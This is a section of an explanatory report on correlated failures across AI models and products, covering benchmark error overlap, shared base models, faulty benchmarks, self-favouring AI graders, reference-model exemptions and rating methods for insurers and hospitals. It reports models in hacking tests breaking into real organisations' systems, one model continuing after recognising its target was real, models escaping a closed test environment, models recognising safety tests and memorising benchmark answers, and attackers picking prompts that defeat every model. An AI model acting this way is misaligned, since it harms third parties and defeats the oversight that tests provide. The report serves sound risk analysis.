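Random picks are also a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 80% of the mistakes on a question and the other two attract 10% each, two independent models that both err will agree 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is above the 60% agreement on HELM. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison. For each pair of models, it uses the remaining models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match.

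Jo and two co-authors, including Raghavan, made the most direct challenge by reanalysing data from the same two leaderboards. They fitted a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, then measured only the agreement that difficulty and accuracy did not explain. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of AI models it became slightly negative.

But the same researchers showed that this correction can hide real similarity. When they ran it on OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed almost independent of one another. With no other models for comparison, the correction attributed their shared mistakes to hard questions. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies, which got some of those questions right.

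A cleaner experiment gave the same result. The team trained 40 versions of one kind of program, a random forest, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The 40 seemed unrelated when compared only with each other, and their similarity became visible only when the team added other kinds of program to the comparison. An insurer whose clients all use similar products could easily conclude from its own data that those products are unrelated.

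Some shared structure remained under closer analysis of the models on Hugging Face, which come from a wider range of developers. These models fell into two clusters that matched developer and model family rather than strengths in particular subjects. Jo and co-authors conclude that there is some monoculture among them. For HELM, they can't tell whether the models are nearly independent or so alike that the method misses the similarity.

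More data of the same kind would not fully settle the dispute. The team proved that any pattern of joint mistakes can look independent if the analyst allows enough hidden differences between questions, so someone has to decide beforehand which differences count as difficulty. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, and they doubt that difficulty explains why similarity rises with accuracy. Difficulty could still explain much of the overall level of similarity.

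### Similar writing

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", because multiple-choice questions leave little room for variety. The paper reports detailed results for 25 of the models, with 50 responses from each model to each request. A program turned every response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings got a similarity score close to 1.

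Responses from a single model were very repetitive, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in China and the United States, had an average similarity of 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores look high partly because of the baseline used for comparison. Responses to two unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same request score higher because they share a topic and a format. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs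 in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format explain only part of the effect.

The critics also confirmed that models often give the same answers. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. However, people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither team has comparable human answers. Asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés made the responses measurably more varied, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

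For a risk manager, this finding is at best indirect evidence of shared failures, because ten products that all call time a river haven't failed. It is useful mainly as a warning that models from different companies can have the same habits, including in tasks where nobody can mark the answer right or wrong.

### Agents and harmful responses

Failures overlap much more between agents that run on the same model. In the experiment behind the 0.92 correlation mentioned earlier, one agent failed on 39.4% of its tasks and the other on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports that both failed on 36.3%, which is 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

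In some of the set-ups, the second agent worked on what the first had produced, so a bad handover could have caused both failures. But failures were also strongly associated between agents that worked in parallel on models from different vendors, where a handover can't explain the result. The odds ratio there was about 18.5, where 1 would mean independence. If each agent failed on 38% of tasks, both would fail on about 29% of them, twice the rate expected if their failures were independent.

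Using several copies of one model can provide almost no protection against errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model bet on the answers to 50 questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, which made the ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time. The correlation varied by model, from 0.59 for copies of Llama to 0.83 for copies of Mistral.

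*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) estimates how much of this overlap a buyer could remove by mixing models. It tests whether agents can work out what their teammates know or intend. Most of the overlap came from some teammates being hard for any model to read, which by itself produced joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if models failed independently. For two small models, this difficulty accounted for all of the overlap. For Claude Opus 5.5, joint errors were 1.66 times as common as difficulty alone predicted, so replacing copies of Opus with different but equally accurate models would prevent about 40% of them. The rest would remain because they are due to difficulty.

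How similar agents' failures look also depends on how specific the categories are. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and the software around it, and grouped them under 536 specific descriptions. Some of the errors persisted when the model or the software changed. But 264 failures in the broader category of "incomplete" work fell into 163 different groups. An insurer that recorded only that an agent hadn't finished its task would count different faults as the same one.

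Models' safety failures overlap less than their exam mistakes might suggest, at least across model families. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven models and found harmful responses in about 3.7% of cases.

| | Independent failures | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which at least one model failed | About 1,400 | 509 |
| Prompts on which all seven failed | Practically none | 18 |

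The expected figures are too simple because they are based on every model having the average failure rate on every prompt. Only about half the prompts were malicious, and a harmless question rarely leads to a harmful answer. But even if all the failures had fallen at random among the malicious prompts, all seven models would almost certainly never have failed on the same prompt.

The three models in Google's Gemma family shared more failures. On 43 prompts, all three failed and no model from another family did. Adding the 18 prompts that every model failed brings the total to 61 on which all three Gemma models failed. If they had failed independently, there would have been about one.

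### Where the similarity comes from

**A shared base model** is the cause with the best evidence. On HELM, two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions they both missed, and one of the two appears to be the other with vision added. The Gemma results also support this. Buyers can't always tell when models share a base. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of the roughly 3,100 questions they both missed (99.87% agreement). No public statement links the two models.

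Buying AI systems from several sellers doesn't prevent shared failures if the sellers all built on the same model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes this problem in insurers' own software. If a shared model misread one type of building, it would distort the calculations of every insurer that uses it. The insurers might still lose different amounts, because they cover different buildings and adjust the model in different ways.

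Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of shared failures, but this is hard to test because most leading developers don't publish what they train on. Jiang and colleagues raise the possibility that companies use some of the same data pipelines. Models in the same family share data, a base model and training methods, so their common failures don't show which of these is responsible.

**Training on other models' outputs** could pass mistakes from one company to another. If a developer uses a rival's model to write training examples, and that model confuses two drugs with similar names, the new model may learn to confuse them too. Jiang and colleagues also mention this explanation but don't test it. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which rules out copying within a company but not between companies.

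**Similar safety training** has some indirect support as an explanation for shared failures. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose faster with accuracy among instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* has a title that attributes similarity to a related stage, in which a model learns from choices between pairs of answers. But both stages also teach a model to be helpful, polite and concise, so a study of safety training itself would need to compare models that differ only in that training.

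Capable models may also become similar without copying anything, because they are all learning about the same world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways, so they may share vulnerabilities. Choosing a model with an unusual internal design may not be enough to avoid this similarity. Goel and colleagues looked at Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, and found little reason to expect it to add much diversity.

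This similarity is not inevitable. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites earlier research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. A developer could in principle choose among them for diversity without losing accuracy.

### Whether a weakness in one model carries over to others

Some weaknesses in one model also appear in others, more often within the same model family. In the test with 6,000 prompts, 509 caused at least one of the seven models to fail. Those prompts made about three models fail on average, but only 18 made all seven fail. A weakness in one model is therefore a good reason to test others in its family promptly, and some reason to test other developers' models.

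An average understates the danger from attackers because they can choose which prompts to use. Someone who wants to misuse many products at once can ignore the 491 prompts that failed against at least one model and use the other 18, which worked against every model tested. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 is a real example of a failure carrying over between models, since Anthropic defended its model partly by showing that weaker rivals would produce the same result.

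### From test answers to serious incidents

The correlation between models' exam mistakes may be a poor estimate of the correlation between their serious failures, because the harm depends largely on what happens after a mistake. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* includes two kinds of teamwork. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on one another's hints, shared misreadings removed the benefit of having several teammates, and the damage built up. When agents assigned tasks instead, their errors rarely did any harm.

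Exam results also don't measure shared causes of failure outside the models, such as a cloud outage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds another shared cause, changes in legal doctrine, since one court ruling could make many companies liable for something their agents have been doing for years. Two models with unrelated exam mistakes would be equally exposed to both. Incidents could therefore be more or less correlated than test answers.

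Even on a test, someone has to examine shared failures one by one to find their cause. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) studies programs that different agents write from the same specification. When several programs fail in the same way, it traces the failures back to the code and compares them with the specification and the reference solution. This can show whether the agents shared a blind spot or the specification was unclear, which a correlation between their failures can't show.

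### Finding a fault once and fixing it everywhere

Sharing a model also has an advantage, because every customer who adopts the provider's corrected version benefits from the fix. Suppose the hospital group's ten products all use one model with a hidden fault, and the staff who use each product have a 10% chance of noticing it in any month. The chance that somebody notices it in a given month is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. On average the fault lasts about a month and a half, so the ten products have a combined exposure of about 15 months.

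If each product instead used a different model with its own hidden fault, each fault would last ten months on average, and the total exposure would be 100 months. A single shared model could be much safer for faults that do a little damage every week, such as occasional wrong doses that a pharmacist usually catches.

The calculation assumes that the provider repairs the fault immediately, that every seller installs the repair, and that the fault gives some warning. If a bad update stops all ten products at once, finding the cause quickly will shorten the disruption but won't prevent it.

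*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes it as somewhat reassuring that most application developers keep a backup with another provider, ready to take over. It also notes that a single provider usually runs several model families, which tend to fail in different ways. A backup with another provider protects well against an outage, because two companies' servers seldom stop on the same day. It protects less well against an input that makes the first model fail, since the results for agents from different vendors suggest that the same input will make the second model fail more often than its separate rating implies.

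## When tests, evaluators and past results are shared

Even if the hospital group bought ten products built on ten unrelated models, all ten ratings could be wrong. Raters often use the same test questions, the same AI models to grade the answers, or the same outside firm, and a mistake in any of these can affect every rating at once. This shared rating error differs from a shared failure of the systems, where each rating can be right and the buyer goes wrong only in combining them. A shared rating error makes the separate failure probabilities wrong before the buyer combines them.

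The insurer in the earlier example covers twenty products, each rated at a 5% chance of failure a year, and can pay for up to four failures. Suppose all twenty ratings come from one test that overlooked a hazard, and each product's real risk is 10%. The chance of five or more failures in a year then depends on both problems:

| | Ratings are right (5%) | Ratings are all too low (really 10%) |
|---|---|---|
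| Products fail independently | 0.26% | 4.3% |
| Half of each product's risk has one shared cause | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Replacing the products with unrelated ones would move the insurer from the bottom row to the top row but leave it in the right-hand column.

The errors have this large an effect only if they are in the same direction. If ten of the products really had a 2% risk and the other ten had an 8% risk, the chance of five or more failures would be about 0.22%, slightly lower than if the ratings were correct.

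With a shared rating error, the insurer would see about two failures a year instead of one. But even if the ratings are right and the products fail independently, two or more will fail in about 26% of years. The insurer would need several years of claims to be sure the ratings were wrong, and by then the sellers will have replaced most of the products.

### Faulty questions

The best-documented shared errors are in tests of coding and mathematics, because their owners and users have gone back and checked the individual questions.

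SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source software projects. A model reads the description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026 it audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

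They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In 49 of these, the hidden tests required the solution to be written in one way, for example with a function name that the description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the full 500, so a model that could solve only the sound tasks would score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and progress had slowed, probably in part because of flaws in the test.

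A second fault instead raised scores. The tasks and their solutions are public, and models that had seen a task in training were more likely to pass it. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all recite details of some tasks. A buyer who compared two models' scores would therefore have been comparing how much each had memorized as well as how skilled it was.

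OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Others used it too, including the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, which published scores for current models in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In July OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect, and how two separate reviews then examined those tasks:

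| Reviewers | Tasks judged broken | Share of the 731 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
| Five software engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate is about 30%. The reviewers looked only at tasks the filter had marked, so they could have missed faults in the other 445.

Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this benchmark. If no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 73%, even using the lower count of broken tasks. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks. The agents' review found only about 30 tasks with tests lax enough to accept an incomplete solution, so models probably passed others by guessing what the tests required or by already knowing the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is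 broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Keeping test questions private reduces copying, but it also lets fewer people spot mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians, and nearly all of them are private. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns FrontierMath, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of them. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

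Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. The faulty version would therefore have worked nearly as well for choosing the best model for mathematics, but it could have badly misled anyone who needed to know whether any model had passed a fixed level of ability. Comparing the models with one another would not have revealed the problem.

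All three benchmarks measure capability, and the audits don't show how common such faults are in safety tests. But raters also use capability tests to judge danger, and when those tests reject correct answers, models look safer than they are. Suppose a rater certifies any model that scores below 75 on a test of 100 hacking tasks, and 30 of the tasks reject correct solutions. No model can score above 70, so the rater certifies every model, even one that can solve all 100 tasks.

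### AI graders that favour similar models

A language model that grades answers may favour some models over others. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports signs that some models favoured their own answers. GPT-4 picked its own answers as winners about 10% more often than human judges did, and an early Claude model picked its own about 25% more often. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure of a bias.

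In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) trained models to tell their own summaries from those of people and other models. The better a model became at this, the more it favoured its own summaries.

Goel and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that the bias extends to other models that resemble the grader. They had models reply in their own words to questions with known answers, then asked other models to judge whether each reply was correct. Graders were more generous to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's actual accuracy.

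The adjustment matters because a strong model's own answers may be better, which would justify its preference for them. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using tasks with answers that a program could check. Much of the strong models' preference for themselves was justified, but they still tended to prefer their own answers when those were wrong. These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how large the bias is in a current grader.

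The invented test of 1,000 questions about medicines in the previous section shows how this affects a grade. Two models each answered 800 questions correctly. Suppose the second model grades the first without an answer key, and accepts only answers it would have given itself.

| | Grader's mistakes unrelated | Grader's mistakes similar |
|---|---|---|
| First model's real accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Score from the grader | 65.3% | 79.2% |
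| Real mistakes that the grader accepts | 13 of 200 | 72 of 200 |

The similar grader gives the same work a much better score. That score is also close to the true one, so a rater who checked only the total would be satisfied. But the grader accepted 72 wrong answers and rejected 80 right ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the total.

The 72 accepted mistakes are the ones the two models share. If all ten of the hospital's products wrongly listed a certain dose as safe for children, and the grader made the same mistake, the test would record no failures. A grader of this kind is least likely to report the faults most likely to appear in many products at once.

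Taking a vote among several AI graders helps only if they make different mistakes. Two raters who use the same grader will tend to agree, and the risk manager could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### One contractor, four developers

Between July and September 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had entered the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that tests models before release, was involved in all of these cases:

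| Developer | Public since | What the models entered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems of three organisations; a fourth case followed in September |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A website |
| Meta | 5 August | One company's systems |
| Google | 18 September | Systems of three companies |

The companies' statements agree on the cause. The models had instructions to break into fictional targets inside a closed environment, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names Irregular and blames a misunderstanding between the two firms. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) reports that Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and that Irregular called Meta's case "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. OpenAI says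 that Irregular told it on 29 July of a similar error, which had led a model to attack a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

Google's tests took place in May, and the public learned of them only through the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* describes a similar coincidence of names in one of the three break-ins. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended.

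Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models got out of a closed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute also reported attacks on real people and projects during one of its own tests, in which it had allowed internet access. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* treats both as separate from the Irregular cases.

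It is less clear how many incidents Irregular's error caused. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario and argues that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic, however, describes three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Both ways of counting are useful. An insurer would count every organisation that suffered a loss, but a researcher who counted four developers' cases as four independent warnings would overstate the evidence about their models.

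The models also reacted differently to the same opportunity. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued after it recognised that its target was real, while a newer internal model stopped. Anthropic cautions that its cases were not a controlled comparison. Google says Gemini stopped each time.

The error was hard to notice. Anthropic found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one run in 23,500. Irregular says that the models usually went wrong late in a simulation, after hundreds of steps, and that records of a hacking test look suspicious even when the test is working properly. Clients typically want results within 48 to 72 hours. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, also cited time pressure, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Anthropic's fourth case dates from January, so the problem went undetected for about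 six months.

The error affected so few runs that it can hardly have changed any model's overall score. It matters more as evidence that one firm's mistake can enter the tests of four competing developers without any of them noticing. This mistake was discovered because it affected real organisations. If Irregular had instead built a hacking task that no model could solve, all four developers' models would have looked a little less dangerous, and no outsider would have had a reason to complain.

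Sharing a contractor also has an advantage, because the contractor can correct its own environment and warn every affected developer. Irregular says it did both in late July, once it understood the problem. Buyers got no such warning, and when The Record asked in August whether other clients were affected, Irregular declined to answer. Google's case became public six weeks later.

Only a few firms do this work. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had cited Irregular's tests in its safety reports on four models, and that Anthropic and the UK government both used Irregular's scoring framework. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each will examine something different, which lowers the risk that they all make the same mistake. But Anthropic had also been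 talking to METR about an outside review of its incidents, so even developers that look for the best evaluators may end up with the same ones.

Replacing Irregular would not remove the risk. In October, AI agents tried to break into Epoch AI's website during an outside evaluation that involved another firm, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data.

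### Models that rely on an earlier model's assessment

A developer can also reuse the result of an earlier assessment. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, published in 2025, covers the most capable models and specific "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons. Developers who sign it normally have to bring in independent outside evaluators before release and give outside researchers free access to the model afterwards. They may skip both for any risk on which the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

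The reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It has normally gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models.
- Nobody has other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three more:

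- The developer has analysed how the model could cause harm and does not foresee a materially different scenario.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin. The developer may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk is higher.

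If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the steps it skipped.

The case for this rule is that it avoids duplicated testing. A developer may release a large model and then several smaller or cheaper versions of it. Outside evaluators are scarce and expensive, and testing a slightly weaker version leaves them less time for new models. Repeating tests on a nearly identical model also adds little information, just as the ten near-identical patient histories added little to the test of the letter-drafting product.

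Every successor may inherit a fault that the first assessment missed. Suppose five models in a family share a serious fault, and a full outside evaluation has a 90% chance of finding it. If outsiders evaluate only the first model, there is a 10% chance that they miss the fault and all five models reach the market with it. If different evaluators test each model with new, independent methods, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if they all repeat the first evaluator's tests, the chance stays close to 10%. The exemption therefore makes a missed fault much more likely only if evaluators would have used new methods on the later models.

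The benchmark condition depends on sound benchmarks. If faulty questions cap every score at 70%, a reference model and a much more capable successor could both score 70% and count as equally safe. A newer model might also score well on safety because it recognises the test more often.

Small increases could also add up. If each new model is allowed to exceed its reference model by one point and then becomes the reference for the next, the tenth successor could be ten points above the model that outsiders examined. The Code limits this by requiring a full assessment of the reference model, but it is debatable whether a model that skipped outside evaluation meets that requirement.

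### The precedent in medical devices

The United States has used a similar rule for medical devices since 1976. Under a route called 510(k), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The manufacturer usually doesn't have to run clinical trials. The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an even older device, so a chain of comparisons can go back decades without anyone having tested the first device thoroughly.

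This happened with the ASR XL, a hip implant with metal joint surfaces. The FDA cleared it in 2005, and its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010 after data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, traced the implant's predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Those predicates included metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because the implants failed too often.

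In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that the route was not designed to establish whether a device is safe and effective. It recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it. Most devices on this route carry moderate risk, and many differ only slightly from products doctors have used for years, so a full trial of each would cost a lot and probably reveal little.

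There is also some evidence that problems pass from one device to the next. Kadakia and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) found that devices were about six times as likely to have the most serious kind of recall if their predicates had had one. Part of this difference may come from the type of device, since a heart pump is riskier than a thermometer whatever its predicate.

The EU's Code is stricter than 510(k) in two respects. It normally requires a full assessment of the reference model, and it makes developers act when that model loses its status. Under 510(k), a device that its maker has recalled can often still serve as a predicate. However, the Code's second protection only works once someone has found the fault in the reference model. Outside testers of the successor models would have another chance to find it, but the exemption lets developers leave them out.

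## Ways to rate for shared failure

To find out how many of the hospital group's ten products could fail together, someone has to record what the products have in common, compare their mistakes, or work out what would happen to the whole set if a shared component failed. Each method takes resources. A more varied set of products can also be worse than a less varied one.

### A list of what each product depends on

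The easiest remedy is to list the product's components. The seller would tell the rater which base model the product uses, where its training data came from, which safety filters check its output and which company hosts it, with version numbers. The rater would publish the list beside the grade. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* names foundation models, cloud infrastructure and agent frameworks as shared dependencies that could turn one AI failure into thousands of insurance claims.

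For the hospital group, ten such lists might add up to this:

| Component | Products that use it |
|---|---|
| Language model A | 6 of 10 |
| Cloud company B | 8 of 10 |
| Safety filter C | 5 of 10 |

The risk manager may have known about the language model, but she would now learn that an outage at the cloud company could stop eight products, including some that run on other models.

Sellers can easily list the components they get from suppliers because they know their own contracts. Keeping the list current is harder because sellers and their suppliers can change components without telling anyone. Since January 2025, banks and insurers in the EU have had to keep similar registers of their contracts with technology suppliers, which supervisors use to find suppliers that too many firms depend on.

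A public list would also help attackers, who could use it to find the component that would let one attack reach the most hospitals. Some sellers would refuse, for commercial reasons, to reveal their training data. A rater could publish codes such as "base model 14" instead of names, which would still let a buyer see that two products share a component. But anyone who learned what one code meant could find every product that uses that component.

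The list also doesn't show how much a shared component matters. Two products may have been trained on the same public dataset and never fail together. The Google and Writer models have no publicly known link, yet they gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question that both missed.

### Two pairs with the same ratings

Comparing results item by item can reveal shared failures. Suppose a hospital group wants two scan readers and will call a patient back if either one reports a tumour. A rater tests four products on the same 10,000 scans, all of which show a tumour. Each product misses 200, so all four get the same rating.

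| | Products A and B | Products C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by each product | 200 | 200 |
| Missed by both | 80 | 12 |
| Missed by at least one | 320 | 388 |
| Failure correlation, *r* | 0.39 | 0.04 |

If the group scans 2,000 patients with tumours a year, A and B together will miss about 16 of them, while C and D will miss two or three, so the group should buy C and D. If it called patients back only when both products reported a tumour, A and B would be the better choice, because they would miss 64 patients a year and C and D would miss about 78.

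For this comparison, the rater has to keep a table of whether each product was right on each scan, with one row per scan and one column per product. Publishing the scans would let developers train on them, so the rater could instead send the table to a trusted body, such as a government testing centre, with a code in place of each scan. That body could count the joint misses without seeing the scans, then publish *r* for each pair of products and the number of scans that every product missed.

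Counting shared failures is easy, since even twenty products form only 190 pairs. The main difficulty is persuading raters to use the same items, and enough of them. With 500 scans instead of 10,000, A and B would miss about four of the same scans on average, and C and D fewer than one. In about 7% of such tests, A and B would share no more misses than C and D. Common items also give every rater the same blind spots, so they should make up only part of each test.

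The harder problem, which Jo raised, is that the measured overlap depends on which items and models a researcher includes. For example, a trusted body that chose mostly blurred scans would find highly correlated errors in nearly every pair of models.

### Rating the whole set

A rater could also grade a set of products as a whole. Credit rating agencies did this for pools of loans before 2007 and got it badly wrong, partly because they had to choose the correlation themselves. The Basel rules on bank capital take that choice away from the bank. A bank that uses its own risk models estimates each borrower's default probability, *p*, but the rules fix ρ, the correlation between hidden scores in the one-factor model. For ordinary loans to companies, it is very nearly

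ρ = 0.12 + 0.12 · e^(−50*p*)

The bank then has to hold enough capital for a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse.

| Default probability in an average year | ρ under the rules | Default rate in the bad year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 3.4% |
| 1% | 0.19 | 14% |
| 5% | 0.13 | 28% |

The correlation falls as *p* rises because a weak company often fails for reasons of its own, while a strong one is more likely to fail only when the whole economy does. The same may be true of AI products. If a seller has removed most of a product's own faults, a larger share of the remaining risk will come from components the product shares with others.

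If a supervisor applied the Basel values to the insurer's twenty products, each with a 5% chance of failure, the insurer would have to prepare for between five and six failures, but it can pay for only four. A fixed ρ would also stop raters from choosing a low correlation to please a client. But the supervisor would have no long record of AI failures to base ρ on, and a mistake would affect every insurer.

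Another weakness of the Basel formula, and one that matters more for AI, is that the capital it requires for a loan doesn't depend on what else the bank holds. Under the same formula, twenty AI products built on one model would need the same reserve as twenty built on different models. A separate rule on concentration normally limits a bank's lending to one borrower, or to a group of connected borrowers, to 25% of its core capital. A hospital group could similarly limit the share of its departments that depend on one component.

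A stress test deals with concentration directly. The tester assumes that a shared cause has occurred and counts the consequences. For the hospital group, the published result might be "An outage at cloud company B would stop eight products, and the group can cover for one." The tester needs the lists of components and a plan for what each department would do without its product, but no estimate of correlation. The risk manager learns what an outage would do, but not whether to expect one every five years or every five hundred.

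Supervisors already run tests of this kind on many firms at once. In November 2026 the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers, published the results of one for general insurance. *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026), from Lloyd's, presents the results as a sign that the Lloyd's market is resilient. A future test could include the failure of a widely used AI model.

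Rating a set of products is expensive because every buyer has a different set. A rater can sell the same product rating to a thousand hospitals, but a rating of these ten products is useful only to this hospital group. An insurer or regulator could spread the cost by running the same few scenarios for many buyers. The tester also has to think of the right scenarios. If no scenario covers a failure of safety filter C, the set may pass and the risk manager may feel safer. Publishing the result for each scenario, instead of a single grade for the set, would at least let her see what the tester left out.

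### Reopening the ratings of related models

If one model has a serious failure, a rater could reopen the ratings of every model in its family. The rater would need a list of related models, a written definition of "serious", and enough detail to reproduce the failure. It would mark the related models' ratings as "under review", with a date, and later publish whether each rating had changed. Credit rating agencies do something similar when they put a borrower on a watch list.

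Fully retesting every related model after each failure would soon become too expensive. If each model in a family of twelve has a serious failure every two years, the family has six failures a year. Each failure would reopen the other eleven ratings, which adds up to 66 retests a year. The rater could start with a short test that gives each related model the input that caused the failure and 300 variations of it. If the variations are different enough to count as independent trials, a model that passes all 300 probably fails on fewer than 1% of such inputs. Only models that fail the short test would need a full review.

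Family-wide review gives developers a reason not to report faults. A company that reports a fault in one of its models would put the ratings of the whole family in doubt, while a competitor that doesn't report its faults would keep its ratings. Such review would therefore work best where the law requires companies to report serious failures, or where raters are more lenient about faults that developers report themselves.

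A review could also cause a joint failure. Suppose the hospital group's insurance covers only products with a valid rating. If a rater suspended the ratings of everything built on language model A, the group would have to switch off six products on the same day, even if none had the fault. Something similar happened in September 2008, when credit downgrades of the insurer AIG allowed its trading partners to demand billions of dollars in collateral at once, and the US government had to rescue it. A rating under review should normally stay valid for a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless the rater has evidence of immediate danger.

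### Different raters and changing tests

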